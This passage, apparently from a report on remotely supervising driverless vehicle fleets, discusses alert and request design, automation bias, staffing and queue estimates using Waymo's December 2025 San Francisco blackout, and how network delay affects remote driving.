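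More than half of the announcements in the false-alarm group were true, compared with only 16 per cent in the worked example, so the result looks worrying for remote assistance. However, the students and pilots had other work competing for their attention, and in quiet periods every group of pilots caught every failure. An assistant who is waiting with nothing else to do will probably open a request promptly, however many false alarms came before it. Distrust might show only after they open it. They might double-check the scene, as the pilots did with their gauges, or glance at it and approve whatever the car proposes because the car is usually fine. Neither experiment shows which is more likely.

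Some unneeded requests may do less damage than others. In *The influence of distraction and driving context on driver response*, Lees and Lee reserve "false alarm" for a random warning that makes no sense to the driver. They call a warning "unnecessary" if the software judged a situation hazardous and the driver did not. An assistant can see why a car asked about cones that turned out to be on the pavement, but a request about an empty road looks like a fault.

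### Alerts that state how likely a problem is

Designers can also give the alert more than two levels. In *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems*, Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk (2014) had 44 students run a simulated chemical plant. The students did arithmetic while a monitoring system checked 100 containers, 30 of them faulty, and raised 68 alerts. They had no other information about a container when deciding whether to repair it.

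One group saw only red alerts, which were right 43 per cent of the time, and responded to 38 of the 68. Another group saw red alerts for containers that were very likely faulty and yellow alerts for containers that might be. This group responded to all 16 red alerts but only 12 of the 52 yellow ones, and made better decisions overall. Adding a third colour improved decisions further.

The improvement came from fewer unneeded repairs. The number of faulty containers that people let through did not fall, probably because people mostly ignored the yellow alerts, which marked roughly half of the faults that the system detected. About 15 of the yellow alerts were true, compared with about 14 of the red ones.

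A fleet should therefore not let assistants skip requests that the software marks as probably unneeded. Assistants could still use the label to decide which of several waiting requests to open first. They also have an advantage over the students because they can look at the camera pictures. In *Investigating benefits of likelihood alarm systems in presence of alarm validity information*, Wiczorek, Balaud and Manzey write that giving operators information to check an alarm is a known remedy for the habit of ignoring alarms.

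### Telling the supervisor where to look

An accurate alert can still be useless. *Can We Ever Escape from Data Overload?* (Woods, Patterson and Roth, 1998) quotes a mission controller who was on duty when lightning struck Apollo 12. So many alarm lights came on that they were "absolutely no help at all". After the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, an operator there said he would have liked to throw away the alarm panel.

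Woods and colleagues argue that people are good at finding what matters in a mass of data, provided they know the context and the display helps them see patterns. A reading means little until the person knows what is normal, what else is happening and what they are trying to achieve. A good alert therefore directs attention to what has changed and why that might matter, so that the person can judge whether to stop what they are doing. During a fault, they have to make this judgement while the process keeps changing. For example, when an automated car stops at traffic cones and requests help, traffic builds up behind it while the supervisor is still working out what the request means.

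*Alarm information in fault diagnosis* (1991) reports that efforts to reduce alarms have not always improved operators' performance, because messages that look redundant may have kept operators up to date with the process. Two short lines of history in the request, such as "slowed for roadworks sign" and "tried right lane, stopped at cone", would give an on-call supervisor some of that background without an alert for each event.

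A sound reaches a supervisor who is looking away from the screen, but speech is a poor way to deliver the details. In *Comparing Verbal Media for Alarm Handling*, Stanton and Baber found that people responded more slowly to spoken alarms than to written ones, though they handled the fault about as well. A listener has to wait for the end of the sentence and cannot glance back at it. A short tone followed by text avoids both problems. In a shared control room, the tone should play only in the headset of the supervisor handling the request.

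Obermayer divides alerts into four levels of urgency, from messages that do not intrude on the operator's work to those that require an immediate response. A driverless fleet could use a similar scale to separate a car waiting in a parking bay from one standing on a level crossing. The scale only works if the system uses the lower levels. *Sorting the Wheat from the Chaff* (Stanton et al.) lists alarms that merely report status among the typical problems in control rooms.

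**Time left.** A time limit is more definite than a colour, but a moving car can rarely give the supervisor much time. With the 33-second handover delay from the earlier example, a car at 50 km/h travels about 460 metres before the answer takes effect, so it would have to ask for help long before it could detect the cones. Most cars will have stopped by the time the answer arrives. For a stopped car, the time left is how long it can stay there before waiting becomes a problem, for example because a bus needs the lane.

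A supervisor needs to know where the vehicle is and where in the picture the difficulty is. In *A User-Centered Teleoperation GUI for Automated Vehicles*, Wolf and Diermeyer (2025) asked nine people with experience of remote operation to rate 57 kinds of information from 0 (irrelevant) to 2 (necessary). The four who rated it for remote assistance gave more weight to maps, routes and trip information than the five who rated it for remote driving. An outline around the puzzling object can save the supervisor from searching the picture for it.

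**Reason for asking.** A one-line reason that arrives with the request takes up little space and saves the supervisor from guessing which of forty objects in view stopped the car. For the moment of handover, the same experts rated explanations of the ADS's behaviour at only 0.50 for assistance and 1.40 for remote driving, compared with the maximum of 2.00 for the camera picture in both cases. But they were judging what should stay on the screen permanently, rather than what should arrive with a request.

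One of the four experts on assistance wanted the car to send a set of ready-made commands with its request, and Motional's cars already send a proposed plan. A proposal saves the supervisor from working out a path from scratch, but it also makes it easy to approve the plan without looking properly, as seems to have happened at Scania.

### How the question can narrow the search

The question itself can take several forms.

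| Form | Example at the cones | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | Is the left lane closed? | One click, and the ADS can use the answer directly | The supervisor may check only the left lane |
| Multiple choice | Which lanes are open: left, right, both or neither? | Covers more of the possible layouts | The right answer may not be on the list |
| Open | What should the vehicle do here? | The supervisor can raise any problem | Slow to answer, and the ADS may not be able to interpret the reply |

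Suppose an automated car asks its supervisor a yes/no question: do the cones ahead close the left lane? They do, but a worker beyond them is holding up a stop sign for traffic in the right lane. The supervisor looks at the cones, correctly answers "yes" and moves on without telling the car about the worker. An open question would have made the supervisor look for anything that might affect the car, and they would probably have seen the sign.

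One argument for a narrow question is that the automated driving system (ADS) keeps using its own sensors and may well detect the worker itself. A narrow question is also quicker, which matters when the car is blocking a road. It is most dangerous when the ADS has misinterpreted its situation, because the ADS then asks about the wrong thing.

Two known effects, framing and automation bias, make this danger plausible. Framing occurs when a question's wording influences the answer. Automation bias is the tendency to go along with an automated system even when other evidence contradicts it. The CAA's *Flight Crew Reliance on Automation* (2004), a review by the UK's aviation regulator, concludes that dependence on automation leads crews to accept what the aircraft is doing without monitoring it properly. In the gauge experiment, students agreed with 35 per cent of the false alarms, although they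 could check the gauge and knew which kind of error to expect. Some may simply have misread the gauge, which was hard to read.

This evidence is indirect. It shows that people follow automated systems into mistakes, but neither source varied the wording of a question or measured what people overlooked elsewhere in a scene. A proper test would show remote assistants the same recorded scenes with either a narrow or an open question, place a hazard outside the area the narrow question covers, and compare how many people in each group reported it. Until someone runs such a test, the claim that narrow questions make people miss hazards is a reasonable suspicion. Designers can easily guard against the problem by adding an answer such as "something else is wrong" and showing the whole scene before highlighting the cones.

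### When an expected alert does not appear

Supervisors may also act when a vehicle needs nothing from them. In *Do Not Adjust Your Set!*, Bogg and Birrell (2026) studied this with 24 participants, who watched fleets of three, five, seven and nine automated vehicles for 15 minutes per fleet, with one video for each vehicle. Participants had to notice when a vehicle was stuck and assign it to an imaginary second operator.

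Each video had a timer that ran while the vehicle stood still and a line of text that gave the reason for the stop, such as "Stopped In Congestion". If the vehicle calculated that it needed help, the text showed this. A coloured border on the video normally turned amber after ten seconds at a standstill. Participants had learned that amber meant the vehicle had stopped but would probably move again soon.

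In each session, Bogg and Birrell left out the amber alert for one vehicle's final stop. They designed half of these stops to invite an intervention, for example by having the vehicle stay put after the lights turned green. The other half were ordinary delays. Participants intervened more often without the alert, both when an intervention made sense (p = 0.004) and when it did not (p = 0.002). Bogg and Birrell had expected participants to overlook more of the vehicles that needed help.

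Participants were also more likely to intervene the longer a stop lasted, with a correlation of 0.83. Stops for passengers getting in or out lasted 45 seconds on average and accounted for 54 per cent of unneeded interventions. One participant explained that as time passed without news, they began to doubt that the stop was deliberate. The text mattered most. Participants intervened 92 per cent of the time when the vehicle asked for help and 6 per cent of the time when it did not. This fits the suspicion about leading questions but doesn't confirm it, because following the text was usually right.

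Bogg and Birrell attribute the extra interventions to two psychological effects. In the Zeigarnik effect, an unfinished task, such as a journey interrupted by a stationary car, keeps drawing a person's attention. Action bias is a preference for acting over waiting because acting feels more responsible. On their account, the amber border reassured participants that the vehicle had detected the delay, so they could accept doing nothing as a proper response.

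A simpler explanation is that participants may reasonably have concluded that something had broken. They had learned that a green border meant the vehicle was not stopped, so a border that stayed green during a long stop contradicted both the timer and the video. The missing alert also always came at a vehicle's last stop, when participants had been watching longest, and each participant saw only four such stops. A group that never had amber alerts would help separate the effect of having no alert from the effect of losing an expected one.

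The alert also discouraged interventions that the researchers had wanted. They advise sending a confirming message when the vehicle is working as expected and no message when it is unsure. That might work for people who watch the screens all the time and can notice when a message is missing. It would be a serious mistake for on-call supervisors, because a car that sends no message when it is unsure never gets help.

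Status messages are still useful to on-call supervisors after they open a request. If a car accepts an answer but doesn't move, the supervisor may think the answer failed and send another. A message such as "waiting for cyclist to pass" gives them a reason to leave the car alone.

### A weak request and a better one

Suppose the car at the cones sounds a loud chime and shows a red banner with this text:

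> Vehicle 214 needs assistance. Left lane closed. Proceed in right lane? Yes / No

A better request would sound a short tone in one supervisor's headset, show the live picture of the whole road and display this:

> Mill Road westbound, 30 m before Park Street. Stopped 8 seconds ago at roadworks. Cones slant across the road and the software cannot tell which lane they close. Safe to wait, but blocking a bus.
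>
> Which lanes are open? Left / Right / Both / Neither / Cannot tell / Something else is wrong

| Weak request | Better request | Reason for the change |
|---|---|---|
| Loud chime and red banner every time | Short tone, then "Safe to wait, but blocking a bus" | The supervisor can tell how quickly to answer, and red keeps its meaning for emergencies |
| "Vehicle 214 needs assistance" | The place, and how long the car has been there | A supervisor who missed the trip learns nothing from a vehicle number |
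| "Left lane closed" | "The software cannot tell which lane they close" | The weak version presents a guess as a fact and hides the reason for asking |
| "Proceed in right lane?" | "Which lanes are open?", with the proposed path shown only after the answer | The supervisor interprets the scene before seeing the car's plan, a precaution against automation bias |
| Yes or no | Six possible answers | A supervisor who sees the worker with the stop sign has a way to report it |
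| Nothing after the answer | "Waiting for cyclist to pass" | The supervisor knows that the answer arrived and has no need to send another |

At 240 words a minute, the better request's 49 words take about 12 seconds to read, compared with 3 for the weak one. It is faster overall only if it saves the supervisor at least 9 seconds of working out what the picture shows. A pin on a map could replace the address, and an outline around the cones, added once the supervisor has seen the whole road, could replace most of the third sentence.

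## Staffing for the wait before a supervisor is free

A car has to wait until a supervisor is free to open its request, however clear the request is. The wait was 10 of the 33 seconds in the earlier example, but it can grow to many minutes even if no supervisor works more slowly. It depends on how many cars share each supervisor, how often they need help, and whether their requests all arrive at once.

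### How many vehicles one person can serve

Robotics researchers use the term fan-out for the number of machines one person can operate effectively at the same time. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, derive it from two quantities. Neglect time (NT) is how long a robot keeps working acceptably after the person stops attending to it. Interaction effort (IE) is roughly the time the person then spends getting it going again. Together they give the robot attention demand (RAD), the share of the person's time that one robot takes up, and fan-out (FO) is its inverse:

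RAD = IE / (IE + NT)

FO = 1 / RAD = (IE + NT) / IE

Suppose a car drives for 15 minutes between requests and each request takes 30 seconds of a supervisor's time. The neglect time is 900 seconds, so one supervisor could serve (900 + 30) / 30 = 31 cars. If the car drives for an hour between requests, the number of cars rises to 121.

A high fan-out can simply reflect a slow robot. Olsen and Goodrich point out that slowing a robot down increases its neglect time, so a driverless car that crept through town would seem easy to supervise. They also expect interaction effort to rise as one person takes on more robots, because there is more to remember about each.

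The formula also assumes that no two robots ever need help at once. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, add the waiting that occurs when they do. They call the time a person spends on one vehicle interaction time (IT), and they count two kinds of waiting time (WT) on top of it:

WT = Σ WTQᵢ (i = 1 to X) + Σ WTSAⱼ (j = 1 to Y)

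FO = NT / (IT + WT) + 1

WTQ is the time a vehicle spends in a queue while the operator deals with another vehicle, and X is the number of queues that form. WTSA is the time lost because the operator has not realised that a vehicle needs attention, and Y is the number of times this happens. With no waiting, the formula is the same as Olsen and Goodrich's. If the car above waits 20 seconds for each answer, fan-out drops from 31 to 900 / 50 + 1 = 19.

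The revised figure includes queueing time, even though a car in a queue takes up none of the supervisor's time. It makes more sense when read as the number of cars at which, on average, one car per supervisor is stuck, either waiting or getting help. Cummings and Mitchell present it as an upper limit, not a prediction of how many vehicles someone could actually handle.

In a test of the idea, 12 people each supervised four simulated military drones in two half-hour sessions. A drone spent 81.5 seconds on average getting help and 35 seconds in a queue. When an operator had not noticed that a drone needed attention, the average delay was 264 seconds. Including the waits cut the predicted capacity by 36 to 67 per cent, depending on how much the software helped. The worst result came from software that highlighted future periods of high workload and suggested schedule changes. Operators became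 so absorbed in fixing the predicted problems that they neglected drones already in trouble. Only three people used each version of the software, so the percentages are rough.

On-call supervisors should lose much less time this way, because the car alerts them. They can still lose time when they miss an alert, as happened at Scania, or when a car never requests help. For a fleet with a good alert, the wait for a free supervisor is probably the larger problem.

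### A queue with Waymo's numbers

In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 agents on duty for 3,000 vehicles, or about 43 vehicles per agent. Estimating the wait for an agent also requires knowing how many requests come in and how long each one takes. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, reports that all seven companies the senator questioned refused to disclose how often their vehicles need help.

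Waymo's ratio of remote agents to cars doesn't by itself show how often the cars ask for help. If a request takes 30 seconds, 70 agents could answer nearly three requests per car every hour, so the ratio is consistent with each car asking every 21 minutes or only once a day. Human Progress, a website that collects good news about technology, nevertheless takes the ratio as evidence that the cars handle the vast majority of situations themselves. It contrasts Waymo with China, where it says regulators long required about one remote operator for every three vehicles.

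The rest of the calculation therefore assumes that all 3,000 cars are on the road, any agent can take any request, and each request occupies an agent for 30 seconds. The 70 agents can then answer 8,400 requests an hour. If each car sends one request per hour of driving, 3,000 requests arrive each hour and occupy 25 agents on average. If each car sends four, 12,000 arrive and the backlog grows by 3,600 an hour, or one request every second.

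The backlog can't keep growing at that rate, because there are only 3,000 cars and a waiting car sends no new requests. It would level off at about 830 cars, each waiting about six minutes, and would reach half that number in about ten minutes.

| Requests per car per hour of driving | Agent's time per request | Requests an hour at first | Capacity an hour | Backlog growth an hour at first | Wait once the backlog levels off |
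|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 s | 3,000 | 8,400 | None | Almost none |
| 1 | 45 s | 3,000 | 5,600 | None | Almost none |
| 4 | 30 s | 12,000 | 8,400 | 3,600 | About 6 min |
| 4 | 45 s | 12,000 | 5,600 | 6,400 | About 16 min |

Adding 15 seconds to each request makes no difference to the wait on a quiet day but nearly triples it on a busy one. Agents could easily take that much longer if the scenes are harder to understand.

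Many requests resolve themselves before anyone opens them. If half of the 12,000 did, the remaining 6,000 would cause no lasting backlog, but about 50 of the 70 agents, or 71 per cent, would still be busy at any moment. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which operators performed significantly worse once they were busy more than 70 per cent of the time, so even then the agents would have little spare capacity.

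The assumption that any agent can take any request is also optimistic. The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reports that only Waymo's Event Response Team, which is based in the United States and manages crashes and safety incidents, can move a stopped vehicle. The team is part of the 70 agents, and Waymo doesn't say how large it is. A car that needs the team could wait a long time while other agents are idle.

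### The San Francisco blackout of December 2025

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a PG&E substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and knocked out many traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask an agent to confirm that it is safe to go.

Waymo (2026) gave a timeline of the day to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates its passenger service. Its cars began meeting dark traffic signals at about noon and had no notable trouble for some hours. At about 3 PM the company began recalling some cars because its own facilities had lost power. At about 5 PM confirmation requests rose well above normal and agents took longer to reply. The cars were programmed to wait for an answer, so some stood at dark intersections and added to the congestion. At about 5:55 PM Waymo suspended its ride service and sped up its efforts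 to park cars or bring them back. Service resumed the next day, except where the power was still out.

Between noon and 11 PM, 829 Waymo vehicles were in the affected area at some point. They made 1,593 stops that met the commission's definition of a stoppage, at least two minutes during which a car cannot proceed without outside help. More than 96 per cent ended with the car driving on by itself, and people had to retrieve the rest. Some press reports and a city summary treat the 1,593 stops as separate cars, which nearly doubles the number of vehicles involved. Waymo says some of the stops happened away from dark signals, because of ordinary congestion or other drivers' erratic behaviour. It at first refused to release the figures, claiming they were confidential.

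Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), a blog post from the following week, gives the company's explanation for the surge. Waymo had introduced the confirmation checks out of caution when its fleet was smaller, and they had worked in smaller outages. This time its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals in one day, and even occasional checks added up to more requests than the agents could answer promptly. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) notes that the outage also knocked out cellular networks, which may have worsened the problem, though Waymo blames the backlog in its accounts.

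Waymo had nearly an hour between the surge and the suspension. At a hearing in March 2026, its representatives said that PG&E had been too optimistic about when power would return, and that Waymo's practice is to get riders to their destinations before pausing service, according to The Voice of San Francisco. Philip Koopman, an expert on automated-vehicle safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not seem to have failed and called the episode an "operational management failure". That seems right, because each car did what its designers intended and the trouble came from hundreds of cars doing it at the same time.

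Since then, Waymo has added an internal alert for sudden increases in requests about dark traffic signals. Staff can also mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars more context and reduces the number of requests they send. The alert fixes a problem similar to Cummings and Mitchell's lost-awareness wait, but at the managers' level. Each agent could see the request on the screen, but managers also needed to notice that hundreds of cars were sending the same one.

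### Why average staffing fails

A company that staffs for the average relies on requests being independent. At one request per car per hour, 3,000 cars send an average of 50 requests a minute, and chance alone would rarely push that above about 70. The 70 agents can answer 140 a minute. In a larger fleet, the total varies even less in proportion to its size, because busy and quiet cars balance out.

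That balancing stops when many cars need help for the same reason. Suppose that 600 cars are in a district where the traffic signals are dark, and each asks about a signal every three minutes. Those cars send 12,000 requests an hour, even if the other 2,400 cars send no more than usual. Doubling both the fleet and the staff doesn't help, because twice as many cars will then be in the district.

Requests probably also get harder when they are most frequent. During the blackout, police officers directed traffic by hand at some intersections, and an agent has to work out what an officer's gestures mean before answering. Requests that would usually resolve themselves also persist, because the traffic signals stay dark. Stanford CIS notes that pictures from that day show some robotaxis blocking others. Answering the second car in such a line doesn't get it moving until someone frees the first.

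### When a stopped car blocks the road

A long wait matters little to a car in a parking bay. In a traffic lane, the harm grows faster than the wait. If a car completely blocks a lane that carries 600 vehicles an hour, 60 vehicles arrive behind it in six minutes and lose three minutes each on average, or 180 vehicle-minutes in all. In twelve minutes, 120 vehicles lose six minutes each, which is four times as much. (This leaves out the time the queue takes to clear, and drivers who find a way round.)

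The harm is worse when an emergency crew is in that queue. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) reports that at least three Waymo vehicles directly hindered emergency services during the blackout. One delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes. Others blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the outage. The SFCTA's summary does not separate the ambulance delay caused by the car from the delay caused by the gridlock around it.

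Responders had trouble reaching anyone who could help. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) and other outlets reported that city dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and that one stayed on hold for 53 minutes. The hotline was separate from the queue of requests from the cars, but Waymo told the hearing that the surge in requests had slowed both. A deputy chief of the fire department said that even when firefighters get through, the remote operator sometimes cannot move the car. Waymo said that its own roadside crews or tow trucks made 62 retrievals and that responders moved a car themselves twice. The city's director of emergency management complained that her responders were becoming "default roadside assistance".

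San Francisco had seen this on a smaller scale before. City fire and transport officials documented dozens of unexpected stops that held up traffic in the months before the state approved Waymo's commercial service in August 2023, according to Mexico Business News' *California Probes Waymo Robotaxi Stalls After SF Power Outage*.

In *When Stopping Fails*, Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues (2026) argue that the minimal risk condition, used as a fallback, reduces the risk of a collision but assumes that everyone else can adapt to a stationary vehicle. They collected public reports of cases in which that assumption failed. In 2023, around ten robotaxis stopped together in the narrow streets of North Beach in San Francisco. In Austin in 2024, several cars pulled over in severe weather, as intended, but partly blocked traffic, including at a ramp. In 2026, also in Austin, a car stopped near the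 scene of a fatal shooting and blocked an emergency medical vehicle.

A collection of news reports and public records can't show how often such stops happen or how many crashes they have prevented, but it does show that where a car stops matters as much as whether it stops. A company that relies on stopping to make a long wait safe needs cars that can leave the lane before they stop.

### Ways to shorten the wait

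The most obvious remedy is more staff. At 30 seconds each, 12,000 requests an hour would keep 100 agents constantly busy, and a company that wanted its agents busy less than 70 per cent of the time would need about 143. On an ordinary day with 3,000 requests, fewer than a fifth of them would have anything to do at any moment, and boredom would again be a problem. A reserve that can log in from other work would be cheaper, but it would help only if it arrived within minutes. Waymo's director of product management told the San Francisco hearing that the company already adjusts the number of agents to demand, but this did not prevent the backlog in December. Waymo has since said that it improved its ability to add staff during major incidents, but it would not say how many more it can add.

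**Priority rules** cost much less. Suppose one request in twenty comes from a car blocking a bus lane or a fire engine. With 70 agents on 30-second requests, someone becomes free about every half second, so these cars would wait almost no time if they went first. In the six-minute queue above, everyone else would wait about 20 seconds longer. Priority can't remove the backlog, but it can shift the long waits to the cars where they do least harm. Identifying the urgent cars is the hard part, since a car stopped at a dark signal may detect a siren but not that it comes from a fire engine stuck behind it.

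*FleetAgent* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tries to rank vehicles automatically, using a multimodal language model that runs in the cloud. Each car sends the model a short message instead of video. The message lists nearby lanes and boundaries, detected objects and their predicted paths, and the car's own planned path. The model describes the scene and the plan in words for the operator and gives an urgency score from 0 to 10. A score of 0 means the plan is safe and efficient, 5 means it is safe but inefficient, and 10 means there is an immediate safety problem.

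Peng and colleagues tested FleetAgent on recorded driving scenes from nuScenes, a public dataset. Since human drivers had driven sensibly in most of the scenes, they created bad plans by swapping in a different kind of manoeuvre, such as accelerating where the driver had kept a steady speed. Another language model drafted the descriptions and scores, and people corrected them. FleetAgent's messages were about 625 times smaller than the raw images, and it responded in 4.4 seconds on average. Its rate of intervention failures was 19.9 per cent lower than that of a standard model that read the same information as text.

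These tests show that the model can rate a single plan fairly well, but they did not include a queue, a live fleet or an operator choosing between waiting cars. The scale seems a poor fit for a blackout, because a car waiting at a dark signal is "safe but inefficient" and would presumably score about 5, whether the vehicle behind it is a taxi or an ambulance. A dispatch system would also have to consider what the car is blocking and for how long. FleetAgent could in principle flag cars that have not asked for help, but it relies on what each car has detected, so if a car misreads the cones, FleetAgent will probably be wrong too.

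Fewer confirmation requests would have helped most in December. If the 600 cars in the dark district asked a tenth as often, their 12,000 requests would become 1,200 and the ordinary staff could cope. Marking a region as blacked out does roughly this, because one human judgement replaces hundreds of separate answers. Like any stricter threshold, it leads to more misses, and if the judgement about the region is wrong, the error affects every car there at once.

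A company can also **limit how many cars are on the road**. At four requests an hour and 30 seconds each, 70 agents can keep up with about 2,100 cars, or about 1,500 if agents are to be busy less than 70 per cent of the time. Waymo did limit its fleet, but late. Because cars driving to a depot may have to cross more dark signals, it told them to pull over and park, then brought them back in waves. A fixed rule, such as accepting no new rides in a district once the average wait for an agent there passes two minutes, would take effect sooner and would not depend on how a manager reads PG&E's forecasts. Some passengers would lose rides during false alarms, but that seems acceptable.

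Local crews are the slowest option, especially in gridlock, but they can move a car that has lost its connection or that remote agents cannot move. Without them, that job is left to firefighters. About 60 retrievals in an evening is a lot for a crew sized for occasional breakdowns. One idea raised at the hearing was to pay gig workers from companies such as DoorDash to help. They might be able to close a door left open, but driving a stalled car out of an intersection would take more training and authority.

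## Measuring and limiting transmission delay

Once a supervisor opens a request, pictures have to reach the screen and the answer has to reach the car. Companies usually report the transmission delay as a single number of milliseconds (ms), but different companies measure different parts of the journey, as do different researchers.

### From the camera to the screen and back

Suppose the worker at the cones raises a palm. The car's camera captures the gesture in its next frame, up to 50 ms later at 20 frames a second. A computer in the car compresses the frame, because raw video is too large for a mobile network. The frame then crosses the network to the operations centre, where another computer decompresses it and the screen shows it at the next refresh. The supervisor's answer returns as a much smaller message. The ADS checks it, and the motor, brakes or steering then take a little more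 time to respond.

| Measure | The clock starts when | The clock stops when |
|---|---|---|
| One-way delay | A message leaves the car or the centre | It reaches the other end |
| Round-trip delay | A message leaves one end | The reply arrives back there |
| Camera-to-screen delay, or glass-to-glass | Something happens in front of the camera | It appears on the supervisor's screen |
| Input-to-screen delay | A remote driver turns the wheel | The screen shows the result |

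Round-trip delay is easy to measure because it needs only one clock. Halving it, as some people do, gives the one-way delay only if both directions are equally fast. Motional's data take 300 ms to reach the supervisor and 80 ms to go back, so half the round trip, 190 ms, is wrong by 110 ms in each direction.

The network may account for only a small part of the total delay. Cauchi, Solida and colleagues (2026), in *Feasibility Assessment of Remote Driving via Latency Analysis*, measured camera-to-screen delay in a laboratory. They flashed a light in front of a camera every two seconds and timed how long a sensor taped to the monitor took to detect it. Most results fell between 150 and 160 ms. On the streets of Modena in Italy, the network typically added 18 to 20 ms over 5G, or 2 to 3 ms over a short-range radio link to roadside units. Together, the laboratory and network delays slightly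 exceed the 100 to 150 ms that the paper gives as the typical target for remote-driving systems. A perfect network would have removed at most about a ninth of this combined delay. These comparisons are approximate because the laboratory and street tests compressed the video in different ways.

Supervisors also need to know the age of the picture, meaning how long ago the scene on the screen took place. If camera-to-screen delay is 200 ms and a new frame arrives every 50 ms, the age varies between 200 and 250 ms. If the stream freezes for three seconds, the age rises above three seconds, but on a quiet road the frozen picture looks the same as a live one. A log of delays may not show the freeze either if it covers only the frames that arrived.

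Delay also varies from moment to moment, which engineers call jitter. One test of a 4G network during city driving in the United States found an average delay of 82 ms, with a standard deviation of about 30 ms. Software at the centre can smooth the video by holding early frames and releasing them at even intervals, but this delays every frame as much as the slow ones. Nuro, which develops driverless technology, told the senator that its system reduces buffering, apparently because its engineers would rather have more current video, even if it is less smooth.

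### How far traffic moves in the meantime

Waymo's median one-way delay is 150 ms for agents in the United States and 250 ms for agents abroad. At 30 mph, another car travels about 2.0 metres in 150 ms and 3.4 metres in 250 ms. In 10 seconds, a fairly quick response time for someone who has never seen the scene, the same car travels 134 metres.

If Waymo moved all its overseas agents to the United States, transmission delay would fall by about 100 ms in each direction, and another car would travel 2.7 metres less before the agent's answer arrived. If a clearer request let the agent answer two seconds sooner, the car would travel 27 metres less.

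Two or three metres can still matter when the answer depends on something about to move. A pedestrian at an ordinary walking pace covers about 35 centimetres in 250 ms, which is enough to step off a kerb. A remote driver has to react to every such movement, and the network delay adds to each reaction time.

### Experiments on remote driving

*Enabling Teleoperated Driving in Everyday's Traffic Scenarios* (Neumeier, 2023) reprints the 2019 simulator study behind the often-cited limit of 300 ms. Twenty-eight licensed drivers used a steering wheel and pedals in front of three monitors. They wove between pylons on a curving track, followed a road with a few bends, and parked. The researchers delayed the picture and the driver's commands by 0, 150 or 300 ms each, for a round-trip delay of 0, 300 or 600 ms. The equipment added about 67 ms.

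| Task | Median speed with no added delay | With 300 ms round trip | With 600 ms round trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaving between pylons | 20.1 km/h | 17.9 km/h | 14.9 km/h |
| Following the road | 38.3 km/h | 34.6 km/h | 31.4 km/h |
| Parking | 4.3 km/h | 4.6 km/h | 4.0 km/h |

Among the pylons, people drove more slowly and steered more sharply even with 300 ms of added delay. On the simpler road, they drove about as well at 300 ms as with no added delay, but at 600 ms they slowed down and the car wandered more within its lane. Parking did not differ significantly between delays. Perceived workload rose with each increase in delay. Slowing down probably hid some of the effect on steering, because it gave drivers more time to correct their mistakes.

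Neumeier concludes that a round-trip delay below 300 ms is good enough for skilled and trained operators, but the study did not test this directly because its participants were ordinary drivers.

People who cite the study don't always mean the same 300 ms. *Driving Through the Network* (Trautmannsheimer, Azab and Diermeyer, 2026) summarises it as finding no significant harm at 150 ms and clear harm at 300 ms, which are the one-way settings. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey cites it to claim that 300 ms can make remote driving dangerous, then lists the companies' one-way delays. If the limit is a 300 ms round trip, a one-way delay of 150 ms already reaches it, so the comparison understates the companies' delays relative to the limit. "Dangerous" is also stronger than the results support, since the analysis covered speed, steering, lane keeping and workload rather than crashes.

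**Constant and varying delay.** Several earlier studies found that people cope better with a constant delay than with a changing one. This makes sense, because a driver can learn to turn the wheel a fixed moment early only if the delay stays the same. Neumeier's study did not confirm the finding. It compared driving on a long, winding road, where the delay changed between sections from 0 to 250 ms each way, with much slower driving on a shorter road at constant delays. The different roads and speeds could easily have masked an effect. The delay also stayed the same within each section, so the results are weak evidence about connections whose delay changes several times a second.

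Trautmannsheimer and colleagues tested delay and poor video together in a simulator study. Each of 25 people made five drives past hazards such as roadworks, a rolling box and pedestrians leaving a bus. Four conditions combined 100 or 300 ms of added delay with video sent at 500 or 2,000 kilobits a second (kbit/s). A fifth had no added delay and video at 9,000 kbit/s.

People drove more slowly with the worst combination of delay and video quality than with the best, and they made more steering corrections with 300 ms of added delay than with 100 ms. The crash rate was 2.3 times as high at 300 ms, but there were few crashes, and the data are compatible with a range from about 30 per cent fewer to 7.5 times as many. With 300 ms added and the better of the two degraded videos, average speed stayed within 2 km/h of the best condition. This is encouraging, although people can maintain their speed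 while driving less safely.

Even the best condition had a delay of 413 ms. Trautmannsheimer and colleagues call this glass-to-glass delay, but they measured it from the steering input to the screen, so it is not comparable with the 150 to 160 ms from the Modena laboratory. The study added delay to a system that was already slow, so it can't show whether drivers would notice another 100 ms on a fast one. The paper also reports that delay raised drivers' heart rates, but in its table the interval between heartbeats gets longer as heart rate rises, when it should get shorter. The physiological results therefore need checking before anyone uses them to design a warning system.

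Tests with real vehicles include delays that a simulator can leave out. *5G-Enabled Teleoperated Driving* (2025) compared steering commands with the vehicle's actual steering over about 250 seconds of driving. The combined delay from the network and the steering system was usually low but reached 750 ms. The paper calls the system safe only below 20 km/h, based on a qualitative look at the steering record. In *A Neural Network Based Teleoperation for Remote Controlled Vehicles* (2026), human drivers controlled a one-tenth-scale car over a real wireless network. Commands took about 100 ms to reach the car and information took about 300 ms to come back, similar to Motional's figures. The experiment did not separate the effects of delay from those of lost data.

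*Nonlinear Performance Degradation of Vision-Based Teleoperation under Network Latency* (2026) examined lane keeping by software that steers from camera images and found that performance did not fall in proportion to delay. If that also holds for people, an extra 50 ms could be harmless on one connection and serious on another, and a company's average delay would be a poor guide to its worst moments.

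### Why advice tolerates more delay

A remote driver uses the visible result of each steering movement to choose the next one, and delay interferes with this. If the car drifts left, the driver steers right, sees no change, steers further right, and then finds that the car has turned too far. The faster the car is moving, the larger the error grows before the driver can see it.

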